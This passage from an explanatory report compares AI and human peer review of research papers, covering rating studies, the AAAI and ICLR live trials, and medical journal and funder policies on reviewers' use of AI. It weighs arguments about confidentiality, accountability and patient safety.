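| Alahdab and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3 and three others | 5 | Useful, constructive comments | AI |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | 119 | Detail and variety | Human |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | 40 | Focus, balance, precision | AI |
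| Moshirfar and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 300 | Many comments, line numbers, references | Human |

Some models almost never recommended rejection, probably because they were older. *Revolutionizing Peer Review*, another comparison with human reviewers, found that ChatGPT-4 never did. The models in the cardiology study recommended rejection in 41% of their reviews, and those in Hamroun's 2026 study were, if anything, too severe. The type of manuscript and the prompt may also have contributed to the difference, but GPT-4o's leniency is a poor predictor of what a current model would recommend.

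GPT-4o was among the models that did well at the BMJ and badly in ophthalmology, so the models' age can't explain all of the disagreement about quality. The prompts or the scoring must have made a difference, unless the result from five BMJ submissions was due to chance.

The ophthalmology prompt was two sentences and asked for "major positive or negative comments" and a verdict. The cardiology prompt asked for a thorough review of methods, data integrity and clinical relevance, and the models used a deep research mode, which lets them search for and read other sources before answering. But a custom prompt isn't always necessary, since Claude also did better than the experts in King and Worthington's study when it worked from the experts' instructions.

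The scoring probably explains more. In the ophthalmology study, a review could get more than 1 point out of 3 for detail only if it gave line numbers, which the prompt hadn't requested, and both models averaged 1.00. The number of comments also counted, and most manuscripts had more than one human reviewer. If the observers combined the human reviews, as they did when they rated favourability, the humans had a further advantage. The Review Quality Instrument, by contrast, rewards constructive advice on writing and presentation, which a language model can produce easily and a busy specialist may not bother to give.

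The results from *BMJ Open* and cardiology may not conflict. Kim's data suggest that an AI reviewer can make better criticisms on average than a person, while a group of people raises a wider range. The result would then depend on whether a study scores the quality of each review, which favours AI, or counts the variety of points, which favours people.

A current model could review the 300 ophthalmology manuscripts twice, once with the original two-sentence prompt and once with a detailed one. This would show how much of the earlier models' poor result was due to their age and how much to the prompt. Until then, the BMJ and cardiology results are a somewhat better guide to current models, but both studies are small.

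### Ratings and missed errors

All these ratings measure how useful a review seems to the person or model reading it. This matters because authors are unlikely to act on advice they find vague or wrong. But the ratings are much weaker evidence of whether a reviewer caught the error that should have determined the decision to accept or reject a paper.

Suppose two people review the report of the blood pressure trial in which staff allocated patients by date. One writes two pages of courteous, specific advice on the statistics, tables and discussion, but misses the allocation problem. The other writes three blunt sentences explaining that staff could predict each patient's group and that no revision can fix this. The longer review would probably score higher for balance, suggestions and constructiveness, even though the editor needs the shorter one.

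A careful rater might notice the difference, but only if they knew about the error. The *BMJ* reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in the test papers. An editor who missed as many could not mark a review down for missing the same ones, and might mistake a correct criticism for nitpicking. If both reviews missed the error, the comparison would not reveal it.

The two kinds of quality are somewhat related. In the *BMJ* experiment, the training that at first helped reviewers find more errors also slightly raised the editors' ratings of their reviews. But the experiment compared group averages, so it doesn't show that the better-rated of two reviews usually catches more errors.

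The tasks differed too. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors revise, not to judge whether a paper is suitable for a particular journal. King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved after revision, and Turner points out that their results don't address the editor's decision about what to publish. In an interview in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, a researcher says AI is best at finding inconsistencies that someone can check and weaker at judging novelty and significance. Kim's experts rated the AI criticisms as more significant than the human ones, but a reviewer can make a criticism that is significant for improving a paper without knowing whether the paper is important.

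Researchers could test whether readers prefer reviews that catch serious errors. They could plant errors in trial reports, collect AI and human reviews of each, and ask editors who haven't seen the list of errors to choose the better review. If the editors usually chose the review that caught more major errors, editors' preferences in other studies would be more convincing. If they often chose a polished review that missed a fatal flaw, a high win rate would be weak evidence of safety. Zancanaro and colleagues quote a reviewer of their own paper who similarly objected that a polite and balanced review is not valuable if it recommends accepting a flawed manuscript.

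## How journals and conferences use AI review

Two large conferences on artificial intelligence have tried AI in live peer review, on tens of thousands of reviews. Live trials can show what editors and authors do with an AI review when a real decision depends on it, which experiments that rate finished reviews can't. Medical journals have been much more cautious, mainly because manuscripts are confidential until publication.

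### One AI review for each of 22,977 papers

Submissions to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference roughly doubled for 2026. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors and a review committee that tripled to 28,000 people. The organisers sent 22,977 papers to full review and added one AI review to each. According to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the AI reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered as a sponsor.

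The system went through each paper five times, looking for problems with the story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance. It could run short programs to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. Then it drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The review carried a clear AI label and gave no score or recommendation, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers.

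Authors and committee members could then rate any review on a scale from −2 to +2. The team received 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria and worse on the other three. The table shows all nine except one on which AI reviews did better.

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
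| Raising points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding overemphasis on minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

These ratings come from people who chose to answer and knew which review was the AI's. Only 575 of the responses about AI reviews came from authors, or one for every 40 papers. Authors favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did, and they have less reason to care whether a review helps anyone decide whether to accept a paper.

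Of the committee members who rated an AI review, 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted errors in papers from the previous year's conference. It caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. Like human reviewers, the system sometimes found an error but left it out of its report. The pass that checked significance caught 53% of the planted significance errors, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%.

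Every paper got an AI review, so the conference had no comparison group. Nobody can tell whether the AI reviews led it to accept better papers or led authors to correct more errors.

### AI feedback on about 20,000 human reviews

James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and colleagues did include a comparison group in an earlier experiment at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where they used AI to comment on the reviews instead of the papers. They randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*).

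A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked selected reviews about an hour after submission, looking for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the system flagged that the paper gave results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Only the reviewer and the conference chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

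Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. Most of the others didn't need any, and the rest had feedback that failed an automatic quality check. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. That comparison slightly favours the AI, because it leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be

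$$\frac{5{,}031}{22{,}467} \approx 22.4\%$$

so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

The effect on the reviews was smaller. Reviewers who made revisions after feedback added 80 words on average, but they tended to have submitted early, so they may already have been more conscientious. Across everyone assigned to the feedback group, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group. This is the fairer estimate because it keeps all reviewers in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, as medical trials do with patients.

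ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the aim of the feedback as better discussion between authors and reviewers, not support for or criticism of the paper. Two AI researchers compared original reviews with revised ones, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. However, these pairs came from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, and reviewers adopted only about 18% of all suggestions. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

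This experiment is only indirect evidence about error detection. Zou's team designed the AI not to suggest new criticisms, so its feedback could not include flaws the reviewer had missed. The results do suggest that a journal offering AI advice can't assume reviewers will use it, since nearly three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback were essentially unchanged.

### What medical journals and funders allow

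Many reviewers already use AI on their own initiative. Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review* reports that more than half of roughly 1,600 academics surveyed in 111 countries had used AI while reviewing a manuscript. But in a 2024 study reported by AJMC (2024), 46 of the top 100 medical journals prohibited AI in peer review and another 32 permitted limited use. Of the journals with a ban, 96% gave confidentiality as a reason, according to Journal Metrics, a blog about academic publishing.

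The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, provides the closest thing to a common rule. It expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI, and should disclose any use. Individual journals can be stricter.

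| Body | May a reviewer use AI? | Must the reviewer disclose it? | May the reviewer upload the manuscript? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICMJE | If the journal's policy allows it or the journal agrees | Reviewers should name the tool and its purpose | Not without permission, if the tool can't assure confidentiality |
| JAMA Network | Not by giving a chatbot the manuscript | Yes | No, not to outside AI tools |
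| Elsevier, publisher of *The Lancet* | Within limits | ICMJE's standard | Not to public AI platforms |
| US National Institutes of Health (2023) | Not to analyse an application or write a critique | Does not arise | No |

ICMJE isn't entirely consistent about whose permission a reviewer needs. Its guidance for reviewers refers to permission from the journal, while its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* requires the authors' explicit permission. A journal could satisfy both by asking authors for consent when they submit.

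Since 2023, the JAMA Network, the group of journals that includes *JAMA*, has required reviewers to answer questions about their use of AI, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues. As of August 2026, the network's rules also banned uploads to external AI tools, according to the manuscript-editing company Editage. The ban was probably not new then, because the scientific illustration company BioRender had recorded a similar instruction in March. Elsevier and several other large publishers restrict the use of public AI platforms, according to Academic Jobs' *Major Publishers Formalize Policies on Generative AI in Peer Review*.

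The National Institutes of Health (NIH) rule covers grant applications, not journal articles. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from any use of generative AI for their critiques. The US National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* is narrower and forbids uploading applications to AI tools that the agency has not approved.

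Some medical publishers are also allowing some use of AI in review. Researchers comparing AI and human reviews of submissions to four BMJ journals ran the manuscripts through a private, secure system. Frontiers has launched its own AI platform for reviewers, according to Briefly. Neither is comparable to the AAAI or ICLR trials, in which thousands of people used AI output while deciding on real papers.

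### Is it "dangerous and unethical" to rely on people alone?

Geekweek goes much further than these rules. Its summary of Rust's experiment says relying on people alone is becoming "niebezpieczne i nieetyczne" (dangerous and unethical). Readers could easily take this for the researchers' conclusion, but the phrase appears in the outlet's own bullet points, without quotation marks or a named speaker. Geekweek mentions coverage of the experiment in *Science*, so the phrase may come from an interview there, or it may be the reporter's own. Гоменюк reports no such claim and doesn't regard the models as a full alternative to reviewers.

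One argument for adding AI to human review is patient safety. Doctors choose treatments partly based on published trials, so a flaw that reviewers miss can harm patients. An AI check costs very little and finds many flaws that reviewers miss, so an editor who knows this and still doesn't run one is taking an avoidable risk with patients' health. This argument doesn't support removing human reviewers.

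Finding more flaws with AI does not necessarily prevent harm. The AI has to find a serious flaw that the reviewers missed, someone has to recognise that the criticism is right, and the journal has to correct or reject the paper. Most of the *BMJ* reviewers recommended rejecting the test papers even though they had missed most of the errors, so a longer list of errors would often not have changed the decision. At AAAI, few committee members changed their view of a paper because of the AI review.

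AI checks could be worthwhile even if they rarely find a serious flaw that would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose they find one in every 100 trials, and an editor spends two hours checking each AI report. That is 200 hours of work per flaw, including the time spent on false alarms. This would be easy to justify for a trial that could change the treatment of thousands of patients, but hard to justify for a small trial that nobody will act on. If the AI found such a flaw in only one trial out of 1,000, each would take 2,000 hours to find. No journal has published the real rate, so leading medical journals have good reason to start using AI checks on trials and measure the results, but the case for requiring the checks at every journal now is weaker.

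### Objections to a required check

Confidentiality is the objection that journals cite most. NIH reasons in *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* that it trusts reviewers to keep grant applications secret, so giving one to an AI tool breaks that trust. A commercial tool might retain the text, or its developer might train future models on it. This is a convincing reason to stop reviewers from pasting an unpublished trial into any chatbot they like, but a much less convincing reason to stop a journal from running a private system with the authors' consent. A ban without an approved alternative may even make leaks more likely, because many reviewers use AI anyway.

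Another objection is that someone must answer for the decision to publish, which Turner argues still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. A required AI check is compatible with this if the AI only reports problems, as it did at AAAI. It might make editors more accountable, because an editor who dismissed a correct warning could not later claim that nobody had raised the problem. But an editor who can't judge the AI's criticisms and passes them all on to the authors would be only nominally accountable.

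AI could also narrow the range of opinion, because AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do. The effect could be worse across journals than within one. Authors whose paper is rejected usually submit it elsewhere, where new reviewers may notice something the others missed. If every journal relied on the same model, they might all miss any flaw it couldn't detect. This is a serious objection to replacing human reviewers, but hardly an objection to adding an AI report to theirs.

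According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Keeping a Human in the Loop* (2026), Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, expects AI to take over administrative editorial tasks but thinks human editors will remain essential for "scientific taste", or judging which research matters. The complaints from AAAI about novelty and significance support his view. But editors can still use an AI model to check whether a trial concealed its allocation without relying on it to judge whether the trial was worth doing.

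In Boston University's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Future of Peer Review*, Howard Bauchner, a former editor-in-chief of *JAMA*, cites a large trial in which reviewers who knew the authors' identities gave better ratings to papers from richer countries and from countries with higher English proficiency. Bauchner accepts that AI could be biased too, but he doubts that it is more biased than people and believes developers could teach models to disregard who the authors are. That would need testing, although hiding the authors' names from the model would be an easy first step.

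Ananya (2026) warns in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that authors can also manipulate AI reviews. This is another reason not to let an AI review decide whether a paper is accepted.

### Before submission, beside the reviewers or instead of one

Much of this disagreement depends on when AI is used in the process. Authors can use AI to check their papers before they submit them. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Google's assistant gave authors separate feedback on each part of a paper. ICML reports that it helped authors repair gaps in their theory and run new experiments before human reviewers saw the work. Confidentiality is less of a problem at this stage because authors are sharing their own manuscripts.

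For a medical trial, a check on the finished manuscript comes too late to fix some errors. The authors can add a missing detail or correct a denominator, but they can't randomise patients whom they have already allocated by date. A check on the protocol before the first patient enrols could prevent that error. Also, when only the authors see the results of a check, they can ignore a serious problem without anyone else learning about it.

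An AI report alongside the human ones, as at AAAI, gives the editor that information but also more to read. AAAI participants complained that the AI reviews were too long and made too many trivial points. A medical journal could ask the AI for only the few most serious problems, each with the page where the evidence is. Withholding the AI report until the human reviewers have submitted theirs would also be sensible. Otherwise they might concentrate on the AI's list and stop looking for other problems, and the editor would lose the main benefit of having both.

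Replacing a reviewer with AI would save the most human time. Zou helped organise the Agents4Science conference, where three AI systems reviewed all 315 submissions and people reviewed only 79. *Research Analysis*, an informal analysis of the 830 available reviews, found that the three systems disagreed widely, so a paper's chances could depend on which system the organisers chose. This finding is compatible with the evidence that AI reviewers tend to make the same criticisms, because two reviewers can list the same faults but differ about how much they matter.

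There is even less evidence about the long-term effects. King and Worthington, whose results are among the most favourable to AI, did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviewing. They note that earlier researchers recommended AI only as a supplement to human reviewers. Some AAAI participants worried that people would gradually lose the skill of reviewing. Verma points out that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing. If AI took over their reviews, journals could eventually run short of experienced people who can tell when the AI is wrong.
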